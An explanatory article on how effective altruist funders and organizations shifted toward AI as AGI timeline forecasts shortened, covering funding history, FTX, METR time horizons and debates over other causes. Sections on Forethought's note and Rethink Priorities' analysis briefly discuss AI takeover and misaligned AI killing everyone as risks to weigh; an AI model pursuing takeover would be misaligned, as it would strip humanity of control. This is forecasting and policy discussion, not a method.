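# How Effective Altruist Organizations Turned Toward AI as Timelines Shortened

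## What is effective altruism, and where did AI stand in it before 2025?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reason to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Scholars at Oxford University first formalized it. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introductory essay on the movement's website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries have since applied it, mostly through their choice of career, their donations or the organizations they start. From 2025 many EA organizations moved attention, staff and money toward artificial intelligence (AI), because the people running them had come to think AI might transform the world within years. AI was already a central concern by then, and some money had begun to move earlier, partly for other reasons.

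### Principles and causes

The essay sets out four principles. Scope sensitivity means giving more weight to larger benefits, so that helping a hundred people matters much more than helping one. Impartiality means giving no extra weight to those who live nearby or resemble the giver. A "scout mindset" means trying to see the world accurately and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that a dollar or a working year spent on one problem cannot be spent on another. Anyone who accepts these principles has to treat the choice of problem as an open question. People are cause-impartial if they choose only by how much good can be done in each area.

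A cause area is a broad problem that people can work on or give money to. The website's question-and-answer page, *Frequent questions & honest objections*, lists global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, a group that includes pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The case for each usually starts from a gap between the size of a problem and the effort going into it:

- In global health, insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500, by the estimate in *Effective altruism in depth*, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one.
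- Nearly 10 billion land animals pass through US factory farms each year. Advocacy to end factory farming receives about $97 million; US pet shelters receive around $5 billion.
- The US spends around $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics, against some $280 billion a year on counterterrorism over a recent decade, although pandemics have killed far more people.

Many people who work on catastrophic risks are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. But a bad enough catastrophe would also kill people alive today, and some who work on these risks argue for reducing them for that reason alone.

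### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

People in EA commonly compare causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how few resources it already attracts), and tractability (how much further progress extra money or work could bring). Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's largest funder, uses these criteria as proxies for the good done per dollar. A huge problem can rank low if other donors have already funded the best opportunities, or if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

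Lead poisoning is an example of a problem that does well on every part of the test. It causes around 1 million deaths a year, similar to tuberculosis or malaria, and impairs the thinking of many who survive. Yet philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1% of what went to either disease. There was also evidence that action works. In Bangladesh, a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric, and the food safety authority stepped in. A follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. In 2024, Coefficient Giving brought together twelve partners who committed over $125 million to a fund for reducing lead exposure.

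A cause that scores well does not automatically get funded. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, the funder's chief executive, Berger (2024), writes that it had considered lead since 2019 and had a report on the subject by 2021. It held back, at first because another organization was already making grants in the area and seemed to be meeting the need. It took two and a half years to begin serious work, a delay Berger considers a mistake. Judging whether a cause is neglected partly means guessing what other funders will do next, and the guess can be wrong.

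### The main organizations

Coefficient Giving recommends grants and advises donors. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of the money. The couple have given over $4 billion with Coefficient Giving's help. They make the final decisions about their own giving, and Berger noted in 2024 that they had become more involved in decisions than in previous years.

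Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving reflects a change in which donors it serves. For most of its history it had worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), and many outsiders thought the two were the same organization. By 2025, working with other donors had become a core part of its business. Its mission and its way of choosing causes stayed the same.

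GiveWell researches health and development charities and directs donations to the most cost-effective ones. More than 30,000 people gave to it in 2024. Open Philanthropy has also given a very large amount of money to the charities GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's own running costs at 20%.

80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good, through articles, a podcast, a job board and individual advising. Open Philanthropy has been one of its funders, and *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) lists grants to it for marketing and general support.

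The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences, supports hundreds of local groups and operates the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site. Most of CEA's funding in 2024 came from the Open Philanthropy team that builds the field of catastrophic risk reduction. CEA nonetheless describes its approach as principles-first, meaning that it promotes EA's method of choosing causes rather than any single cause.

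Rethink Priorities, which started in 2018, does research to fill gaps in knowledge that hold back efforts to do good. It studies, for instance, how much different animals suffer under different conditions. Funders also commission work from it, including the 2021 report on lead, which Open Philanthropy commissioned.

The same donor therefore funds much of this list. Open Philanthropy was, by Berger's account, the largest funder of EA organizations, so a change in its plans could have effects well beyond its own grants.

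### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI might arrive years before it has effects on that scale, because offices, laboratories and governments could be slow to make full use of it, but EA writers often treat the arrival of one as a sign that the other is close. AI safety is the technical and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from such systems. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually value.

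An AI timeline is an estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. It is best given as a probability distribution, because a single date leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 10% or more. That estimate is compatible with thinking that transformative AI would probably take longer than 20 years, but Open Philanthropy thought it was reason enough to start work, given the possible stakes and how few others were paying attention.

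### AI before 2025

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Its co-founder, Todd, describes how it reached that view in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. The founders began with global poverty in 2009, struck by data showing that some health treatments do many times more good per dollar than others. They moved on to factory farming, which affected larger numbers and received less funding, and then to future generations, who can neither vote nor buy anything. Concern for future generations led them to risks that could end civilization. They first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, and in 2016 they concluded that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of their lifetimes. Todd wrote this account after the organization had narrowed its focus to AI, and it may make the progression look more orderly than it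 was. The ranking itself, though, predates ChatGPT by six years.

80,000 Hours' argument for ranking AI risk first was narrower then. Its older profile of the problem mainly concerned the possibility that powerful AI might develop goals at odds with human interests, according to *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the post that announced the 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI, reports that the podcast still covered a variety of topics, the website carried research on careers in many fields, and the effort going into AI varied between programmes and from year to year. But the advising team had already been giving priority to people interested in AI risk.

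CEA's conferences had shifted as well. In August 2024 its new chief executive, Zach, reported in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that a third of the content on the three main stages at the 2023 EA Global conferences cut across causes. Of the rest, 64% was about reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential), 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. Existential risk therefore made up roughly 43% of all main-stage content. That category includes more than AI, but Zach acknowledged that AI safety had received more attention than any other area and expected that to continue. CEA had partly followed the views of people in senior roles at EA organizations, and Zach worried about a loop in which surveys of such people justify inviting more people who think like them.

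Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015, when few philanthropists were interested. It had few obvious things to fund, so it supported academic research, new institutions and training for people who might work on the problem later. It also gave OpenAI, an AI developer, a reported $30 million in 2017. By the time it changed its name, its AI programme had given over $450 million in more than 320 grants.

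Though large, that sum was a modest part of the total. Berger reported in May 2023 that about 70% of Open Philanthropy's funding through 2022 had gone to what it called global health and wellbeing and 30% to its longtermist areas. The larger share included farm animal welfare and scientific research, and the smaller one covered biosecurity and community building as well as AI. *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of public grant records from several EA organizations, similarly found that about 63% of the $2.6 billion granted since 2012 went to global health.

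So AI ranked first on 80,000 Hours' list for years in which most of the money went to other causes. The ranking and the spending could be consistent, because a funder can think a problem is the most important one and still find few good grants to make in it. Berger gives this as the main limit on longtermist spending in those years. The limit was easing, though, and grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022.

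### The FTX collapse

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA and had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks through a charity called the FTX Future Fund. His later fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

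The first effect was financial. Grantees who had planned around the Future Fund's promises either never received the money or had to return it. Open Philanthropy helped some of them, and it also revised its forecast of total future funding for catastrophic risks. It had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, and without that money the forecast fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of its total funding *F*. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to 1/*F*, so halving *F* doubles it. On this reasoning, the collapse alone made further grants for catastrophic risks, including AI, look more than twice as valuable as before.

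Separately, Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, in large part because Meta's share price dropped, and by early 2024 they had recovered only half of the loss. It responded by roughly doubling its funding bar for global health and wellbeing, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it would still make a grant, to about one extra year of healthy life for every $50. Berger explains that this hurt global health more than work on catastrophic risks because global health opportunities lie close together around the bar, so a small rise rules out many of them, whereas catastrophic risk grants are more spread out and the best stay far above it.

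Open Philanthropy then reviewed how it divided its money. By March 2024 it had decided to try to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants. It had also cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, from $350 million in 2022, partly because GiveWell had become so good at attracting other donors. Progress in AI was one of several influences on the review. Berger had come to expect more transformative outcomes from AI, and thought that new laws and government institutes had made the problem more tractable. The shares and the cryptocurrency exchange would have pushed in the same direction even without progress in AI.

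Leadership also changed in this period, again only partly because of FTX. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, went on leave in March 2023 and then stepped down as co-chief executive, both to work on AI safety. CEA's new chief executive started in February 2024. Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed CEA and other projects, appointed new trustees, and the projects began to separate from it.

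The damage to EA's reputation spread to people who had never dealt with FTX. Open Philanthropy had paid for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. After the collapse, critics mocked it as a castle for effective altruists, and Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell it. Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, argues that shame over FTX led many people to stop calling themselves effective altruists, and that a professional "AI safety" field, until then an experiment, became "the only lifeboat in a storm". He thinks the consensus that AI mattered most was already growing and that the collapse sped it up. This is one participant's impression and would be hard to test. If he is right, some of the people who moved from EA to AI safety after 2022 did so partly to escape the EA label, as well as in response to forecasts about AI.

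## How did expectations about AGI's arrival change?

Between 2020 and the end of 2026, forecasters close to effective altruism moved their predicted dates for AGI or transformative AI decades earlier. Timelines shortened after the large language models of 2022–2023 and again after the first reasoning models of late 2024. They lengthened in the second half of 2025, then shortened again during 2026. The forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. An AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers might arrive years before one that outperforms people at everything.

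### From 2020 to early 2025

Around 2020, median forecasts for AGI near the middle of the century were common. That year Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra used the human brain and evolution as guides to estimate how much computation training a transformative model would take and when a developer could afford it. The median was about 2050. In August 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because an AI that could automate AI research now seemed enough to bring about the rest of the transformation.

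Surveys of AI researchers moved in the same direction. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, asked when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance by 2060. Those surveyed in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave a 50% chance by 2047. But when researchers were asked in the 2023 survey about the full automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two events sound almost alike, so such dates depend considerably on how the question is worded.

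Expectations shifted again after OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, the first reasoning models. These models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an analysis for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) recalls what company leaders expected at the time. In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman declared that the company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected something similar to AGI in two or three.

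The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, then published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research entirely in 2027. It drew a huge audience, though the group itself expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the scenario.

### METR's time horizons

In March 2025 the evaluation group METR published a measure that soon became the most watched in AI forecasting. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. The measure, a model's 50% time horizon, is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs.

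The method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as the logarithm of the human time rises. For a task that takes a person time *t*, and a model with horizon *h*, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success drops off. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), or a little more than tripled each year. Growth then sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by about ten each year. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

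The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January 2026 set, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

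Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also takes more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the later growth more impressive.

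It is unclear how well the measure predicts performance on ordinary work. AI companies train most heavily for checkable software tasks. The people METR timed were also new to the code, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

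*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's reports on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on real research, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. But the OpenAI figure had doubled since March, so performance on real work was also improving, from a lower base.

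### Why timelines lengthened in late 2025

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will be announced. The system must, among other things, pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, so it needs some robotic as well as intellectual ability. The forecast was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and had moved to November 2033 by the time of Wiblin's analysis.

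Wiblin's main explanation is that training on mathematics and code did not improve models as broadly as many people in the industry had hoped. They had expected it to make models better at everything, much as earlier training to follow instructions had carried over to almost any request. The new models got much better at mathematics and code, but they could not reliably book a flight or organize an event.

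The other worry was that further progress would take too much computation. Reasoning models had improved partly by reasoning better and partly by thinking for longer, and more than two-thirds of the gain appeared to come from longer thinking. Letting models think for a minute was feasible, but a hundred minutes for every question would have needed more chips than the world had. More training also looked computationally demanding, because after hundreds of pages of reasoning the model learns only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computation a millionth as efficiently as the earlier method of predicting the next word.

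Older doubts also resurfaced. Models did not keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Software engineering is only part of AI research, so automating it might speed up research only modestly. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The AI Futures Project had left this effect out of its first model, and adding it pushed its forecasts back by one to two years.

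Timelines lengthened in this period even though measured progress did not slow down. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated in August that METR's time horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. But there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then, and it had not arrived. Much of the lengthening thus came from people giving up on a jump they had thought possible. Wiblin is not very confident in the technical explanation, because AI companies had several times run out of one way to turn computing power into capability and then found another.

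### Why they shortened again in 2026

The mood changed while Wiblin was still preparing that analysis. Over December 2025, programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do substantial projects on its own. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind.

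None of the supposed obstacles had visibly gone away. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin attributes the change to more data and computing power, which made a mistake at any single step less likely. Small gains in accuracy at each step make a large difference over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred steps without error about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so about 90% of the time.

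Time horizons jumped as well. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for the previous model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

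Revenue offered a different kind of evidence, about whether customers find the models useful. Anthropic's annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) reached $47 billion in May. The worry about cost also eased. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, found that the cost of completing METR's tasks with AI had stayed at around 3% of what it would cost to pay a person, even as the tasks got longer.

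On the other side, Wiblin points to businesses that the company Andon Labs had put under AI management. One of them, a café in Stockholm, obtained its permits and served coffee, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. AI was getting better at messy work like this, but nobody had a test that could show whether its performance was catching up with its performance on well-defined tasks. Wiblin regards that question as one of the main disagreements between people with short and long timelines.

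Overall, Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year. In January, he could imagine fully automated AI research in 2028, but only with surprising breakthroughs. By July, he found it plausible if existing trends continued. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with those trends, which is a weaker claim than forecasting AGI within four years.

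The AI Futures Project published the most detailed record of the year. Its main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. It cited the faster METR trend and how impressive Opus 4.6 was as reasons.

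*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple method that the group added in August. The method uses *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was currently 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that *u* would be 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, *u* − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the same calculation gives November 2027. The current *u* is uncertain too. A METR study had found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4.

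The largest revision came in November, after METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speedup. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds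 that the superhuman researcher would arrive by the end of 2028.

This big change rests mainly on one assessment, much of which outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Epoch AI, a research group, separately found that progress had accelerated, but its measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

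### Medians and distributions

Most of these figures are medians, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not. For planning, the rest of the distribution matters at least as much. Take an illustrative forecast made at the end of 2026:

| Period | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years (by 2031) | 25% |
| Within 10 years (by 2036) | 50% |
| Within 20 years (by 2046) | 75% |

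The median is 2036, but if the probability is spread evenly within each period, AGI is no more likely to arrive that year than in 2029, with a 5% chance for each. There is a one in four chance that AGI arrives before a five-year project started now is finished, which someone who hears only "AGI in 2036" might miss. There is also a one in four chance that AGI takes more than 20 years or never arrives. New evidence could raise the five-year chance from 25% to 40% without changing the median.

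Real forecasts differ most in their tails. These are the AI Futures Project's August 2026 estimates for an automated coder, on the assumption that developers go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
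| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are within about two years of each other, but the dates for a 90% chance of AGI span four decades. Kokotajlo and Halstead agree about the chance of a very early arrival but differ widely on how late AGI could arrive.

EA organizations have mostly been less specific. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published its own estimate in 2016 of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra's later median was one employee's estimate. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* refers to experts who had come to expect transformative AI sooner and to the author's own shortened timelines, but it gives no date or probability.

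80,000 Hours published a partial view of its own. In January 2026, it changed the wording on its strategy page from AGI by 2030 to AGI within the next decade. It now considers arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030, but thinks neither is more than 50% likely. Its median could therefore fall before or after 2035. For example, chances of 15% by 2030 and 20% for the following five years would put the median after 2035, while 30% and 45% would put it in the early 2030s.

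## Do short timelines make other causes less valuable?

If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2036, someone choosing between causes might conclude that work on AI is worth more, because there is less time left to do it. They might also conclude that all other work is worth less, because AI could solve the same problems first or overturn the conditions the work depends on. People often fail to distinguish these claims when they say that AI trumps every other cause.

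Either claim would favor AI in a comparison. Suppose an AI project and a malaria project each start out doing 100 units of good. If the AI project's value rises to 200, or the malaria project's falls to 50, the AI project does twice as much good. But if only the AI project's value has changed, the malaria project still saves as many lives as before, and someone who can work only on global health should carry on. If the malaria project has lost half its value, that person may need to find a different health project, whatever they think of AI safety.

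### The closing window

When it announced its new strategy in 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that there was a window of opportunity to influence AGI "before laws and norms are set in place". Spelled out, the argument from a closing window has three premises:

- Few people work on the risks from AI, so each extra person makes a large difference.
- Governments and companies have not yet settled on laws and norms for AGI, so they are easier to influence now than they will be later.
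- Work to make AGI go well counts only if people do it before AGI arrives.

If all of these hold, a year of AI work becomes more valuable as the expected arrival gets closer. 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* adds that switching to AI is partly reversible. Someone who switches and finds after five years that nothing transformative has happened can return to their old path, knowing more about a technology that will matter anyway. Going back is easier in some careers than others. The article also calls the next five years crucial because the chance of powerful AI is unusually high until about 2030 and declines afterwards. 80,000 Hours now puts more weight on the early 2030s, so the crucial period probably lasts longer than the article implied.

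The field of AI existential risk is small. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working in it, but thinks the real number is a few thousand because the count covered only organizations that call their work AI safety. The Nature Conservancy employs 3,000 to 4,000 people, and the World Health Organization over 8,000. But the field is growing fast, as the analyst behind the 2025 count had found only about 400 people in 2022. EA organizations also chose many of their other causes, such as lead poisoning, for being neglected, so being small doesn't set AI apart. A small field is also a reason to join it whatever the timelines are. Shorter timelines strengthen that reason mainly because governments and other donors will have less time to join in before AGI arrives.

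There is some evidence that early rules last. Among more than 800 policies put to close referendums in US states since 1900, passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. But those states kept broadly the same institutions throughout, and a change on the scale of the industrial revolution might undo many of the rules made before it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives another reason to act early. Many people in AI safety work at or with the leading AI companies. They would probably have less influence if a government took over AI development, or if Chinese companies moved ahead. But some opportunities may only open later. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord suggests that by 2035 AI could have caused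 double-digit unemployment, and that very different regulation might then be politically possible.

The premise that work counts only before AGI arrives is the weakest of the three. Some work does become obsolete, such as a plan for testing the models of 2028. But according to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, AI could continue research that people leave unfinished. Partial progress on a hard theoretical problem would then keep some value, even if people alone would have needed decades to solve it. One critic replied that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, and that the same hours could go into making existing systems safer. If unfinished work on decision theory can stay useful after AGI arrives, perhaps work on other causes can too, such as a law on animal welfare.

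### Are the shortest timelines the best ones to plan for?

Even if all three premises were true, that would not necessarily mean people should plan for the earliest possible arrival. Forethought compares three scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, it asks how much good a person or donor could do if that scenario came true, regardless of how likely it is.

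For work meant to stop AI from taking over, the note breaks the good done into two factors:

good done = (reduction in the risk of takeover) × (value of a future without takeover)

People usually discuss the first factor. On short timelines, the risk is probably higher and fewer people are working on it, so there is more risk to reduce. But avoiding a takeover is worth less if the future then goes badly for some other reason, such as a handful of people seizing power. According to the note, this is more likely if AI arrives suddenly in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035.

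Two researchers each estimated the value of the future on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. One gave 0.21 for the 2027 scenario and 0.27 for 2035; the other gave 0.044 and 0.068. To do as much good as work aimed at 2035, work aimed at 2027 must reduce the risk of takeover by 29% more under the first researcher's estimates, or 54% more under the second's. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expected China to have more influence by then.

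They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately pass this test. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when nobody has time to start organizations or train people. Waiting also lets resources grow. The note puts the EA community's past growth at 10–25% a year, and at that rate its resources would grow to between two and six times their size from 2027 to 2035. For work on improving the future in other ways, the note tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years.

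The researchers have little confidence in the numbers, and write that a different scenario could easily have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. Their argument that the size of the risk reduction is only one part of the calculation depends less on these estimates.

Todd made a similar argument about careers in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. People become more able to help as they gain experience, but the field also becomes less neglected and harder to influence. The best year to aim for depends on both, and Todd thinks that for most people it is somewhat later than the shortest scenario. Someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be 10 or even 100 times as useful as a new graduate. At the lower figure, even if there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the ten years are up, the graduate can still expect to do five times as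 much good by building a career first, ignoring the effect of the field becoming more crowded. Established people have less to gain from waiting and more reason to focus on the short scenario.

Short timelines don't make bednets less useful, but they do raise the value of AI work for some people, especially those who already have the skills. The effect is less clear for students and donors.

### Will AI make other work useless?

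In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities examined the claim that AI makes other work useless or nearly useless. They had heard it often at an EA conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, including from people working outside AI who had come to doubt their own projects. They identified three arguments for it.

The argument they heard most often is that a superintelligent AI that does what people want will end malaria, factory farming and much else. The team's first objection is that even if AI ends malaria in five years, the lives saved before then still matter. The same reasoning could equally show that AI will solve AI safety, which would make work on that less valuable too. And problems often persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Effective HIV treatments exist, but political changes in the US have removed much of the funding and infrastructure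 for delivering them.

The team suggests asking what a project needs to succeed: new knowledge, cultural change, political or legal change, or economic change. Of these, AI looks most likely to supply the knowledge. AI alone is less likely to be enough for a project that needs several of them, or one whose opponents can also use AI. Meat companies, for example, will use AI to make factory farms more profitable, whereas no industry will use it to make malaria more resistant to drugs. Even an aligned AI might help meat companies, if "aligned" means following the preferences most people have today.

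The best reply in the comments challenged the team's claim that replacing conventional meat would take years because companies would need to build factories for lab-grown meat. The commenter argued that AI could find far more efficient production methods, that newly rich investors could pay for many factories at once, and that the transition might take a couple of years. Clatterbuck agreed that building capacity was not a significant bottleneck, and placed more weight on whether laws and habits would stop people from switching. But culture might also change quickly if alternatives became far cheaper than meat, so this obstacle is much less certain than the one the team began with.

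A second argument is that misaligned AI may kill everyone, which would make other work pointless. The team points out that a nuclear war would also make most present work irrelevant, yet few people think that everyone should work on preventing one. The difference is in the probabilities. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. But even a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and makes a project pointless leaves the project with 90% of its expected value. Only someone who thinks catastrophe very likely should conclude that other work is nearly worthless. A 10% risk may still be an excellent reason to work on AI, but mainly because reducing it would do so much good, rather than because other work loses value.

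The remaining argument is that AI will change the world so much that present plans will be obsolete, so people should save their resources and wait. The team has several answers:

- Some knowledge should last, such as whether chickens are sentient and what makes them suffer.
- A field that stops work loses its experts, and may have nobody left to help when AI arrives.
- Present work on AI is just as likely to become obsolete.
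- If nobody knows whether AI will help or hinder a plan, the possibilities may cancel out and leave the plan as good a bet as before.

The last of these seems too optimistic. People design plans around present laws, prices and institutions, so a large random change is more likely to break a plan than to improve it. This favors plans that depend less on present conditions, but it doesn't show that waiting is better. Past predictions of total upheaval also suggest caution. In 1951 Bertrand Russell expected that by the end of the century, barring something quite unforeseeable, humanity would have died out, fallen into barbarism or united under one government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons still mattered after the atomic bomb.

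The team finds that all three arguments assume that the whole value of the future depends on how AI goes, and that only direct work on AI can affect this. Work in other causes might affect it too. Better evidence about what animals can feel could end up in AI training data, and international cooperation built for pandemics could help in an AI crisis. The team acknowledges that it has not shown these to be the best ways of making AI go well. In November 2025, *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* (Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues) went further, arguing that AI does not fit comfortably into the usual categories of global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and that comparisons between those categories may therefore miss important considerations.

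Several commenters thought the team had chosen too easy a target. One agreed that AI leaves plenty of other work about as valuable as before, but thought AI work was so much more important that it almost always outweighed the rest. The team had deliberately left this question out. Clatterbuck doubted that AI work was generally more important, since some work on factory farming or climate change could have huge effects that AI would be unlikely to bring about. Another commenter worried that people would use the team's reasoning to justify small adjustments to their current work, when they should be asking whether they could do much more good elsewhere. This commenter thought it would be surprising if the best causes were much the same whether timelines were short or long.

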